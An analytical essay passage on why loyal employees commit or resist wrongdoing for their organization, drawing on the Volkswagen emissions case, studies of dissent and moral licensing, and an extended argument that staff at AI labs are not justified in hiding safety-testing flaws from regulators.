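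Volkswagen staff hid the software mainly from two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every device that changed how the emissions controls worked, and the regulators wouldn't have certified the cars if they had known about this one. Customers, who bought the cars as "clean diesel," didn't know either. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the company's plea, Volkswagen also admitted using false statements about the cars' emissions to import them.

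Some managers allegedly knew about the cheating software. The second generation of the engine, which went on sale in the United States around 2011, also contained it. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who allegedly encouraged them to keep the software secret. By then, explaining the faulty parts honestly would have exposed years of false applications.

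The concealment continued even after an employee had told the authorities the truth against supervisors' instructions. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, an account of the statement of facts, reports that an in-house lawyer warned staff that an order to preserve documents was coming. Engineers were told to "check their documents," and several took this to mean they should delete them. Staff heard the message again at later meetings, one attended by 30 to 40 people, and thousands of documents disappeared. When the scandal broke, Volkswagen's head in the United States had blamed a couple of software engineers.

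Much of this fits Ashforth and Anand's account. The software carried over from one generation of the engine to the next, and people could use its names to discuss it without mentioning cheating. But fear of exposure alone, without shared excuses, could explain much of the later concealment, and the deletion of documents looks more like self-protection than routine.

### What the documents can't show about motive

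The court documents contain a good deal of information about who knew what, but very little about why people took part. Prosecutors had to prove that people knowingly deceived the regulators, but didn't have to establish whether they did it out of attachment to Volkswagen, fear of their bosses or desire for a bonus.

Nobody measured how strongly the engineers identified with the company. A long career, such as that of the engineer who joined in 1983, is not proof of loyalty, because people also stay with an employer for the salary, the pension or the town.

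There is more evidence to suggest pressure. The indictment repeatedly describes employees as acting at their superiors' direction, which resembles the compulsory UPB that Wang and colleagues studied. But an employee can follow an order because she fears losing her job, trusts her manager or agrees with the plan, and the order would look the same in the documents in all three cases.

Pay is no easier to establish as a motive. The indictment alleges that the defendants meant to "unlawfully enrich VW and themselves," which includes both the company's interest and their own. Prosecutors also had a legal reason to describe the purpose in financial terms, because one of the charges was conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which involves a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Records of bonuses and promotions would help show what each person stood to gain, but not how much it mattered to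 them.

Interviews might reveal more, although people facing prison have good reason to say they were only following orders. It would be particularly useful to know how the employees who objected in 2006 differed from those who went ahead. The objectors may have been less attached to Volkswagen or less afraid of their managers. Or they may have cared about the company just as much and thought the software would ruin it.

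## When strongly identified members object instead

The Volkswagen employees who raised concerns in 2006 may have been among the most loyal people on the project. Someone who feels a company's failures as her own has a strong reason to stop it from doing something that could ruin it, while a colleague who cares less can look for another job. Some researchers expect identification to lead to unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) and others expect it to lead to objections, but both groups assume that identified employees want their organization to do well.

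### The normative conflict model

The psychologist Dominic Packer developed the second prediction in 2008 as the normative conflict model. *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent* (Bükün, 2021) explains that a norm here usually means whatever most members of a group do. On the pump company's sales floor, the norm is to answer questions about reliability by talking about the warranty. A member experiences normative conflict if she thinks the group should follow a better standard, which may come from her own values, her profession or a competitor. *Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017) gives the example of a cook whose restaurant throws away food it could donate to a homeless shelter.

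Packer's model combines this perception with strength of identification, which gives four cases.

| | Sees nothing wrong with the norm | Thinks the norm is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong identification | Loyal conformity: follows the norm for the group's sake | Dissent: tries to change the norm |
| Weak identification | Passive conformity: goes along without caring much | Disengagement: withdraws from the group or ignores the norm |

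Packer defined dissent by its motive, the desire to improve the group and change its norms. The engineer who tells her director that the sales script will get the company into trouble is dissenting. A salesman who tells a customer about the seal has disengaged if he does it because he is leaving next week and no longer cares about the order.

Groups tend to meet dissent with suspicion and sometimes punishment, according to Group Processes Lab's *Research Program*, a 2013 summary of Packer's work. In 2014, Packer and Miners added costs and benefits to the model, which doubled the number of cases to eight. In one new case, "uneasy conformity," a strongly identified member sees the harm but goes along because the consequences of objecting would be too severe. This is realistic, but it makes the model harder to refute. If loyal employees who think a norm is harmful may either object or keep quiet,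 researchers have to measure the consequences of objecting before they can predict which they will do.

### Experiments on loyal dissent

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested the model in four studies. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and those who identified strongly said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In the next two, which were experiments, participants thought about how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. The last study, which was correlational, found the same pattern when participants gave their opinions in what they believed was an online chat room.

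One of the norms was heavy drinking at the participants' university. Students who identified strongly with the university were more willing to criticize the drinking after thinking about its effects on the university than after thinking about hangovers and missed classes.

Packer and Chasteen manipulated the kind of harm people thought about but measured identification without manipulating it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that drawing attention to collective harm can lead loyal members to object, but weaker evidence that loyalty itself leads them to object. Students who feel attached to their university may also have more friends there and feel safer disagreeing with them. Criticizing drinking in a chat room is also much less risky than challenging a sales director.

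The experiments also did not test harm to outsiders, the kind of harm that matters most for UPB. The pump company's customer is an outsider. An engineer could be quick to object to anything that threatens the company and still care little about what happens at the customer's plant.

Dahling and Gutworth describe two studies by other researchers that found similar patterns elsewhere. In a university soccer league, players who identified more with their team were more likely to dissent if the team had set itself unambitious goals. In the other study, strongly identified Republicans were more willing to defend the Affordable Care Act to fellow Republicans if they saw a conflict with the party's norms and worried about the party's future.

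The effect may be limited to members who feel typical of the group. In three studies with 207, 115 and 107 people, *Loyal peripherals?* found that strong identification went with a greater intention to depart from a norm that didn't benefit the group, but only among members who felt highly representative of the group. A new engineer, for example, might identify strongly with the company and still think it isn't her place to criticize it.

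In a related study at a Turkish university, Bükün tested whether strongly identified members were especially likely to feel normative conflict when a norm threatened the group's image. The 362 employees and 282 students reported more conflict when they saw a threat to the university's image, but the strength of their identification did not significantly change this relationship.

### Breaking the organization's rules for its own good

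Dahling and Gutworth applied the model to constructive deviance, which means breaking an organization's rules to help it or the people it serves, while following the standards of wider society. UPB is also meant to help the organization, but it breaks society's rules instead. The pump engineer would be practicing constructive deviance if she ignored the sales script and told the customer about the seal because she thought an angry customer would cost the company more than a lost order.

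Some earlier studies had linked stronger identification to more constructive deviance, which is breaking an organization's rules for its benefit, while others had linked it to less or found no link. Dahling and Gutworth found that the link depended on how people saw the rules. Among employed students, those who identified more with their organization engaged in more constructive deviance only if they saw a lot of conflict between its rules and a better standard. Among working adults, the link appeared only in those who felt a lot of discomfort about the conflict.

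The results could be mixed because identification makes people less likely to notice that a norm is harmful but more likely to object if they do notice. Suppose 20 percent of strongly identified employees see the harm and half of those object, while 40 percent of weakly identified employees see it and a quarter of those object. Ten percent of each group would object, so a survey that counted only objections would show no difference between the groups.

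But constructive deviance isn't always a moral stand. In another of Dahling and Gutworth's examples, a restaurant employee accepts an expired gift certificate to keep a valued regular customer. An employee who bends the rules for good customers might also lie to an inspector for the company's sake, so these results don't show that loyal employees refuse to do wrong.

Employees who see a problem but don't care about the organization may do worse than stay silent. *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance* (Gutworth, 2013), a survey study, found that normative conflict can lead to either constructive or destructive deviance, depending on how committed employees are to the organization.

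Ethical leaders might also reduce dissent. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* argues that they reduce normative conflict both by improving the organization's norms after listening to employees and by persuading employees that the norms are legitimate. The engineer would stop objecting if the sales director fixed the script, but she would also stop if he merely convinced her that it was fine, and then the customer still wouldn't hear about the seal.

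### When the organization is the victim

Identification seems to restrain some kinds of wrongdoing. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, studied unethical acts that help a supervisor at the organization's expense, such as hiding a supervisor's mistakes from the company. They surveyed 578 Chinese employees three times, two weeks apart. They measured identification in the first survey and how strongly employees felt obliged to look after the organization in the second, then asked about unethical acts for the supervisor in the third.

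Employees who identified more with their organization reported slightly fewer acts against it. The correlation was −0.14 (about 2 percent of the variation), about as weak as the positive one between identification and UPB. Felt obligation statistically accounted for the link. Employees who identified more felt more obliged to the organization, and those who felt more obliged reported fewer of these acts.

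The restraint depended on how much cronyism, or favoritism based on personal relationships, employees saw. The indirect effect of identification through felt obligation was −0.26 among employees who saw little cronyism and −0.07 among those who saw a lot, and the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Where people get ahead by pleasing the boss, employees may see covering for the boss as ordinary loyalty.

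In 2019, Johnson and Umphress found the opposite, that employees who identified more with their organization did more unethical things for their supervisors. Sun and colleagues think the results differ because of who gets hurt. In the earlier questionnaire, they changed the people being deceived from "others" to "the organization." An employee may believe that lying to outsiders to protect her supervisor also helps the company, but she can hardly believe that about lying to the company itself.

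This explanation is plausible, although the two studies also surveyed different people. Loyal employees may be especially unwilling to admit, even to themselves, that they have deceived their company, which would produce a negative correlation even if loyalty did not restrain them.

Identifying with an organization may also restrain employees from wrongdoing that benefits their families. Liu, Liao and Liu (2020), in *For the sake of my family*, interviewed an employee who sometimes brought a son to eat for free at the company restaurant, and another who took the winning ticket out of a company raffle before the party and gave it to her husband. In two surveys of 255 and 233 people, employees whose families were under more financial pressure found more excuses for such acts and committed more of them. This pattern was weaker among those who identified strongly with the organization.

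Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to break the organization's moral norms. But the acts usually harm the organization too, so the employees may have been protecting its interests. The sense of obligation in Sun and colleagues' study raises a similar doubt, because it is an obligation to the organization. An employee who feels it strongly may refuse to hide her boss's mistakes from head office but be willing to hide the company's mistakes from a customer.

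### Reporting inside and outside

An employee who discovers wrongdoing can report it internally, such as to a manager or compliance office, or disclose it to an outsider, such as a regulator or journalist. An internal report gives the company a chance to fix the problem before it becomes expensive. Outside disclosure may save the company from something worse later, but it usually hurts it first. Identification should therefore encourage internal reports more clearly than outside disclosures.

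There is little direct evidence. Dahling and Gutworth list Sims and Keenan's 1998 study of whistleblowing among those that found no link with identification. Sims and Keenan studied disclosures to outsiders, but they measured commitment to the organization rather than identification, and people can be committed to an employer without defining themselves by it.

*Voices of Loyal Members* (Jung and Choi, 2025) analyzed survey data from 442 cadets at a South Korean military institution to study speaking up inside an organization. About 15 days after the cadets answered questions about identification, a randomly assigned peer rated how much each of them spoke up, and supervising officers rated their performance. Cadets who identified one standard deviation more strongly with the institution spoke up about 0.28 standard deviations more, after Jung and Choi controlled for their relationships with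 commanders and how well supported they felt.

Cadets who spoke up also received better performance ratings, but only if they identified strongly with the institution. Officers may be more willing to listen to criticism from someone who obviously cares about the institution, or loyal cadets may make better suggestions. If this holds in companies, the pump engineer may have a better chance of getting the script changed than a colleague who is always complaining.

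But the peers rated cadets on things like making recommendations and suggesting new procedures. A cadet could score highly by proposing a better cleaning schedule, and the institution officially encourages cadets to speak up. A high score therefore doesn't show that a cadet would report a commander for falsifying records.

Group members may be harsher on a critic who seems to side with outsiders. In experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, *Social Identity and Dissent* found that people punished members of their own side more for breaking its norms when they moved toward the rival side's norms. Strong identifiers were especially likely to do this, and were also more willing to break their own side's norms themselves when this meant opposing the rival. Employees who think of regulators as the enemy might react similarly to a disclosure, though the experiments involved political rivals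 rather than regulators.

*Redefining Loyalty*, a 2026 article on political dissenters, adds that groups are especially likely to reject members who dissent when the group feels insecure about its standing. A company is likely to feel insecure during a scandal, when it most needs criticism, so that may be when employees find it hardest to speak up.

### Help or harm, and over what period

Both sets of findings make sense if identified employees do what they think is good for the organization. They may lie when they think a lie will help it, and object when they think the lie will hurt it. Which they do then depends largely on how likely they think the lie is to be discovered and how far ahead they look.

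Suppose the pump order is worth $200,000 in profit, and news that the company concealed a faulty seal would cost it $5 million. If the engineer considers only the company's finances, she should expect silence to benefit it as long as the chance of exposure is below 4 percent ($200,000 / $5 million). Her loyalty then gives her a reason to keep quiet if she puts the chance at 1 percent, but her colleague's loyalty gives him a reason to speak up if he puts it at 10 percent. A survey that measured only their loyalty couldn't predict which of them would tell the customer.

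The profit comes this quarter, but the $5 million loss may be years away, so an engineer who thinks only about the quarter will leave it out of the calculation. At Volkswagen, more than ten years passed between the first version of the software and the guilty plea. In 2006, loyal employees could have sincerely disagreed about whether the software would save or destroy the company's diesel business in America.

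This account also implies that loyalty alone gives employees no reason to object to wrongdoing that benefits the company. If it were certain that nobody would trace a leak to the seal, only the customer would suffer, and the engineer would need some other reason to be honest, such as her own moral standards. Packer's model allows for this, because a member can judge the group's norms by her moral values, but Packer and Chasteen's experiments tested objections based on harm to the group.

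Researchers have tested parts of this explanation separately. Packer and Chasteen varied the kind of harm, but they studied norms such as student drinking, which nobody follows for the university's benefit. Sun and colleagues changed the victim, but relied on another study for comparison. Neither varied how far ahead people looked. A more direct experiment would measure employees' identification, then have them read about the same concealed defect with different forecasts. One group would read that hiding the defect would probably save the company. Another would read that hiding it would save this year's results but probably bankrupt the company within five years. If the explanation is right, the most strongly identified employees should be the most willing to deceive the customer in the first group and the least willing in the second. A third group could read only about the harm to customers,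 to test whether strongly identified employees also object on behalf of people outside the company.

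## Whether a good cause can license wrongdoing

Suppose the pump company also supplies pumps at cost to villages without clean water, and the sales engineer took the job because of that work. When a paying customer asks about reliability, she still keeps quiet about the seal. She may feel that the company does so much good that it has earned some leeway. Or she may reason that the profit on this order will pay for ten village wells, and that the wells matter more than a leak.

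Either way, she feels permitted to mislead the customer. Whether she is justified depends on other things, such as whether the company would really build the wells, what a leak could do at the customer's plant, and whether good results can ever excuse deceiving someone. A cause can therefore "license" wrongdoing in two senses, by making people feel permitted to do it or by justifying it. Psychologists can measure how often a cause makes people feel permitted, but even if every engineer in a survey felt justified, that wouldn't show that any of them was justified.

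### Moral licensing

The engineer's belief that the company has earned some leeway is an example of moral licensing, the tendency to allow oneself a wrong act after doing, or being associated with, something good. A person could use moral licensing to excuse any wrong act, including padding her own expenses. The engineer's reasoning about the wells is different because the wrong act itself serves the cause.

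*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to experiments that Monin and Miller published in 2001. Participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later experiments seemed to show the same effect for honesty. For example, people cheated more after imagining that they had given to charity or recalling a time they had helped someone.

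Good deeds can also lead to more good deeds, which psychologists call moral consistency. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the research, people tend to act consistently when they think abstractly about how a good deed reflects their values, and to feel licensed to behave badly when they think concretely about what they accomplished. An engineer who thinks "I work here because I care about clean water" might therefore be more honest than one who thinks "we installed forty pumps this year."

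The evidence for licensing has become much weaker over time. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. If that were right, about 62 percent of people who had just done something good would behave worse than the average person who hadn't. But published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* One method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is practically zero.

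Attempts to repeat the licensing experiments have mostly failed. An influential 2009 study found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities, but *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) reports that none reproduced the result. Donnelly and colleagues then tested the wider literature by repeating about 20 studies online, drawn at random from a pool of about 110. They aimed for two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Of 25 findings, 73 percent showed licensing in the original studies and 8 percent did in the new ones. The share showing consistency, the opposite effect, rose from 4 percent to 20 percent, and the remaining 72 percent of the new results showed no clear effect.

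Only one licensing finding clearly held up, and it involves something like a good employer. People who earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less of their income for tax. But with 25 findings, chance alone would produce at least one such result almost half the time.

The failures may have occurred because people license themselves mainly in front of others. A meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants found a licensing effect of 0.65 standard deviations when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and about zero. On this view, people who have just shown others that they are good can behave a little worse without losing their reputation. The effect would then disappear in online studies because participants have no audience.

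The figure for observed participants comes from only 11 results and 546 people, so it could easily change. Even if it is right, it may not help explain UPB, because the engineer may be on a private call when she hides the seal from the customer, and nobody listening would know about the village pumps.

### Employers that do good

An organization's good deeds could license wrongdoing by loyal employees if those deeds gave its members moral credit. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested this by hiring people for a real job. They told some workers that the firm would donate an amount equal to a percentage of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programs. They then counted how many workers shirked by taking the pay without properly doing the work.

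In an early version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, based on more than 3,000 workers, the donation increased the number who shirked by 20 percent. In the published version, based on more than 1,500, the increase was 24 percent. These increases are relative, so if 20 in 100 workers would have shirked anyway, a 24 percent increase would bring the number to about 25.

The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and the researchers recorded what they did rather than what they said they would do, so the study is much better evidence of conduct than a questionnaire. But the result seems to depend on wording. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, point out that workers shirked statistically significantly more when the message said the firm was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project," but not when the same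 message left those words out. Perhaps workers felt that the good deed was partly theirs only when the firm gave them a share of the credit.

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in a similar experiment with 3,907 online workers. They hired the workers for a start-up that made software for interior designers and paid them $1.50 to enter information into the contact forms on five designers' websites. Workers could also earn a bonus by telephoning the designers, at 25 cents for a completed survey and 10 cents for a voicemail. The researchers secretly owned all five websites and telephone numbers, and nobody answered the calls, so any survey answers the workers reported were made up.

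About 20 percent of workers skipped at least one form, and 8 percent claimed a bonus they hadn't earned. Some workers, chosen at random, had read that the start-up gave 5 percent of its profits to the community and the environment, and others that it tried to be honest, ethical and fair. Each message reduced the share who shirked by about 3 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. Without the adjustment, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

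The reduction was 5 to 7 points after the researchers excluded the 10% of workers who spent the least time on the message page. This figure is less reliable than it looks because workers who received no message had less to read on that page, so the cutoff may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

Burbano and Chiles suggest that a company's good deeds make workers feel that they share its values, while people's own good deeds make them feel entitled to misbehave. Their data offer some support for this. Workers who said they volunteered and gave to charity more than most were 3 percentage points more likely to shirk and 4 percentage points more likely to claim a false bonus. The pattern held four months later, when the researchers surveyed about half of the workers again about their charity, using a different company's name. But they acknowledge that people who lie about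 bonuses may also lie about how generous they are.

In both experiments, the workers' misconduct hurt the employer, so it was not UPB. This makes the results hard to apply to loyal employees. If a good cause makes workers feel closer to a company, they may cheat it less but also become more willing to lie for it. In a more relevant experiment, workers would have a chance to mislead a customer for the employer's benefit, without gaining anything themselves, and only a randomly chosen half would be told about the employer's good works.

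### The NGO halo

Staff at nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), such as aid agencies and environmental groups, often work for a cause they believe in. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues use the term "NGO halo effect" for the idea that an NGO's goodness can itself lead to unethical behavior. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- moral justification, in which people excuse an act because it serves the mission
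- moral superiority, in which people put the organization's own moral code above laws and social norms
- moral naivety, in which people assume that colleagues at a good organization wouldn't do wrong, so nobody checks.

A manager at an aid agency who inflates the number of refugees in a grant application so that more of them get food is relying on moral justification. If she ignores local employment law because the agency has its own idea of fairness, she is showing moral superiority. A finance director who never audits a field office because everyone there is dedicated is being morally naive.

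*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2024) tested the framework in interviews with 34 NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behavior. The researchers linked 92 percent of the cases to the halo effect: 22 percent through justification, 25 percent through superiority and 45 percent through naivety.

The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers sorted cases into a framework they already had in mind, which is broad enough to cover most misconduct at an NGO. They also did not compare NGOs with ordinary businesses, where people fail to check on trusted colleagues too. The split among the three categories is more informative. Naivety accounts for about twice as many cases as justification, so a good cause may lead to wrongdoing more often by making people less watchful than by convincing them that the end justifies the means.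 Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks similarly expected overidentified members to trust one another automatically and see little need to intervene.

De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, went on to develop a questionnaire that measures how far people idealize their NGO's mission, morals and staff. In two studies with 804 people in total, which de Bruin Cardoso summarizes for the philanthropy research network ERNOP, people who idealized their NGO more also reported more unethical behavior. The association was statistically significant, but with 804 people even a correlation below 0.1 would be. It is also slightly surprising, because idealizing colleagues might make people notice less wrongdoing.

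### Police officers and public officials

Criminologists call it "noble-cause corruption" when police officers break the law to catch or convict people they believe are guilty. An officer might plant a gun on a man she is certain has killed someone, or swear that she saw drugs in plain view when she found them in an illegal search.

The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York City police, reported in 1994 that officers falsified evidence and lied under oath often enough to have their own word for it, "testilying." Many officers saw nothing really wrong with this if it took a criminal off the streets. But the commission couldn't show that officers who believed more strongly in fighting crime lied more. It also found that officers lied to cover up their own corruption, and those officers could still claim they had lied for the public's sake.

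The Birmingham Six case shows what can go wrong when investigators are sure they have the right people. In 1975, an English court convicted six men of bombing two pubs and killing 21 people. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1991, after new tests cast doubt on police interview notes and the forensic evidence. If officers fabricated evidence because they were certain the men were guilty, their certainty helped keep six innocent men in prison for 16 years while the bombers remained free.

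Belief in a public cause may also lead to UPB by making people identify with the organization that serves it. In a survey of 1,012 South Korean public officials, those with a stronger desire to serve the public identified more with their organizations, and those who identified more were more willing to engage in UPB. The link between identification and willingness to engage in UPB was weaker among officials who considered their leaders ethical.

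This pattern is consistent with devotion to a cause turning into devotion to an institution. But the survey relied on officials' own answers and couldn't show which came first. In the field studies by Umphress and colleagues, identification led to UPB only among employees who also believed strongly in reciprocity. Pressure is another possible explanation, since an officer with a quota to meet can bend the rules without being moved by a noble cause. Byun and others found in 2025 that Korean police officers under heavier performance demands were more willing to engage in UPB.

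Questionnaires like these are weak evidence of what people do. In a field experiment reported in *Why (Field) Experiments on Unethical Behavior Are Important*, Alem, Eggert and colleagues found that people's conduct differed sharply from what they had said more than a year earlier they would do in the same situation. Among the studies of good causes at work, only the two experiments with hired workers directly measured conduct under controlled conditions, and they reached opposite conclusions about misconduct that hurt the employer. No experiment has shown that a good cause makes employees deceive outsiders for their organization.

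### The mission argument at AI labs

Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable AI models, have an unusually ambitious cause. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, warned in its stock market prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

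OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained why they build a technology they consider dangerous. OpenAI's charter argues that the company has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society, because advocating for safety would not be enough. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 similarly argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

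There is a reasonable case for a careful lab to stay at the frontier. It can study dangerous behavior that may appear only in the most capable systems. Governments are more likely to listen to it, and other companies may copy its safety practices. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety," in which AI companies compete to be safe. If a careful lab gave up, less careful companies would meet the demand for AI.

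An employee who accepts all this might also conclude that whatever keeps the lab in front serves humanity, but neither OpenAI's charter nor Anthropic's constitution says so. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that commercial success creates pressures, and that the company must be willing to give up that success when the mission requires.

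The conclusion also doesn't follow from the argument. If a lab stays in front by being less careful, such as by skipping a safety test, its lead is worth less to everyone else. Concealment also undermines a race to the top, because rivals can copy only the safety practices they know about. If a lab hides a serious flaw in its testing and releases its model on time, rivals will conclude that its testing methods work and that a careful lab can move that fast.

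### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a lab discovers a flaw in the safety testing of a new model. Telling the regulator would delay the release, while hiding the flaw would raise the lab's chance of leading the field by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that AI is 1 percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe if this lab leads than if someone else does.

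Hiding the flaw then cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percent of 1 point, or 0.02 points. But the flaw itself may be dangerous. If hiding it adds 0.1 points of risk, the lab has made a catastrophe 0.08 points more likely overall.

On this reasoning, hiding the flaw reduces the overall risk only if

rise in the chance of leading × cut in risk from leading > risk that hiding adds.

The two sides are equal at the break-even point, which depends heavily on the first two figures.

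| Hiding the flaw raises the chance of leading by | Leading cuts the risk by | Break-even: hiding may add at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.02 points |
| 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 2 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 2 points |

How much a lab reduces risk by leading depends on who would lead instead. Staying ahead of a reckless rival may prevent a good deal of harm, but if the next lab is just as careful, staying ahead of it does not reduce risk, and nothing can justify adding risk to do so.

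Now suppose that five labs are equally likely to lead, and each believes that its own lead would cut the risk by 1 point. If hiding a flaw raises a lab's chance of leading by 2 points, the lab expects that to cut the risk by 0.02 points. To make hiding a flaw more tempting, suppose that it adds only half that much risk, 0.01 points. Each lab concludes that it should hide its flaw. But only one lab can lead, so each lab that hides a flaw lowers the chances of the other four by half a point each. When all five do it, each gains 2 points and loses 4 × 0.5 = 2, so every lab still has a 20 percent chance of leading, but the risk has risen by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 points.

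A lab that understands this still has a reason to hide its flaw. If the other four hide theirs and it doesn't, its chance of leading falls by 2 points. By its own estimate, that adds 0.02 points of risk, twice as much as hiding the flaw would. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The labs could avoid it if something made all five disclose their flaws, such as a law with inspections and penalties.

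The size of the stakes creates another problem. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting the risk by 0.02 percentage points saves an average of 1.6 million lives, and ordinary wrongs look trivial next to that. Suppose a lab could raise its chance of leading by a tenth of a percentage point by lying to investors, without adding any risk of catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, the lie would save an average of 80,000 lives, so it seems the lab ought to lie. This reasoning would justify almost any fraud, theft or broken promise that helped the lab even slightly.

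Some people who judge acts only by their consequences would accept this if the figures were right. Others would take it as a sign that the method is flawed, because the investors have a right not to be deceived. Many philosophers take the middle position that such rights hold in ordinary life but give way when necessary to prevent a disaster. The labs could still appeal to this position, since they hope to prevent a disaster. But a lie that raises a lab's chance of leading by a tenth of a point is far from necessary to prevent one.

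### The case for exceptions

Complete openness would sometimes be dangerous. Suppose a lab finds that its model can explain how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the full test results would give instructions to anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. OpenAI's charter said the company expected to publish less of its research in the future for safety and security reasons.

A lab can withhold such details without deceiving anyone. It can announce that the model failed a biological safety test, say that it is withholding the details, and give them to a government agency that can check them. Software security researchers do something similar. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In both cases, the people who could fix the problem know about it, and potential attackers don't get the details. A lab that conceals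 a testing flaw from its regulator hides it from people who could help fix it.

This exception is easy to abuse, because a lab could describe an embarrassing result as hazardous. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference unless they know the details, which is a good reason to share those details with someone who doesn't work for the lab.

Some cases for outright deception are also strong. Few people would object if a lab planted false files to mislead criminals trying to steal a dangerous model. The last row of the table is a harder case, where a reckless rival is about to take the lead. If hiding a flaw raises the careful lab's chance of leading by 10 points, and its lead cuts the risk by 20 points, then hiding the flaw cuts the risk by 2 points on average. If hiding it also adds 0.1 points of risk, the benefit is 20 times the harm. If these figures are correct, anyone who thinks deception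 can ever be right will find it hard to call it wrong here.

### Biased estimates

Nobody can look these figures up, so the lab's own staff have to estimate them, and they have several reasons to err in the same direction. They probably joined because they thought the lab was more careful than its rivals. If they identify with it, they want to think well of it, and those who own shares will be richer if it leads.

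Two fairly modest errors can make a clearly harmful act look like a close call. In the original example, the harm of hiding the flaw is five times the benefit. Suppose, though, that the staff think their lead would cut the risk by 2.5 points when the true figure is 1, and that hiding the flaw would add 0.05 points when the true figure is 0.1. They will put both the benefit and the harm at 0.05 points and conclude that hiding the flaw makes no difference overall.

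The problem gets worse when several people can act alone. Suppose each of five managers could hide the flaw without asking the others, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that hiding it is best. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them hides it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if most people at a lab judge such cases well, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the lie.

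Bias can also lead people to be too cautious. A manager who fears prison may exaggerate the danger of hiding a flaw, and a regulator may delay a useful model for no good reason. This is a reason to seek better estimates, which people outside the lab can help provide.

### What outsiders could have corrected

A lab that hides a flaw also loses its best chance to find out that it has misjudged the flaw. If it tells the regulator, outside researchers can examine the problem and may find that it is ten times worse than the lab thought, or that it hardly matters and the release can go ahead. Other labs may use the same flawed test. If disclosure would lead them to fix it and cut the risk by another 0.03 points, hiding the flaw leaves the risk higher by that amount, which the original calculation omitted and which exceeds the whole benefit of 0.02.

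The calculation also assumes that nobody finds out. If exposure would lower the lab's chance of leading by 20 percentage points, because customers and governments would stop trusting it, a 10 percent chance of exposure cancels the 2 points it hoped to gain. An employee should not be sure that the misconduct will stay secret, since many people at Volkswagen knew about the emissions software and it was still exposed.

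### Binding rules

A regulator who knows that a lab will lie whenever a lie seems to serve humanity can't rely on anything the lab reports. The lab may be telling the truth about its latest model, but it would give the same assurances if it were lying. Its willingness to lie therefore harms it even if it never does, and a calculation about whether to disclose a single flaw omits that harm. A lab that always told the truth about its safety tests would lose a little whenever a lie would have helped, but other people could act on what it said.

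The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to this kind of argument in 1956. If a rule exists because following it usually does good, he argued, it is "rule worship" to follow it when breaking it would clearly do more good. His objection is strong when people can tell which cases are the exceptions. At a frontier lab, the people deciding would have to identify those cases using biased estimates, in secret and probably under deadline pressure, so they may do better in the long run by following a rule that is occasionally wrong.

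The criminologist Carl Klockars suggested another answer in a 1980 essay on the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find out where he has buried a girl alive. Klockars thought that police officers do face situations in which only dirty means will achieve a good end, but he argued that society should punish officers who use those means, because otherwise they will use them too readily. An officer who believes that a life depends on it can still break the law and accept the punishment.

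This works less well when the wrong is secret, since nobody can punish a lie they don't know about. An engineer at an AI lab who believed she had to lie to the regulator would have to confess later, when the truth could no longer do the damage she feared. If she isn't willing to, she has some reason to doubt that she is lying for humanity's sake.

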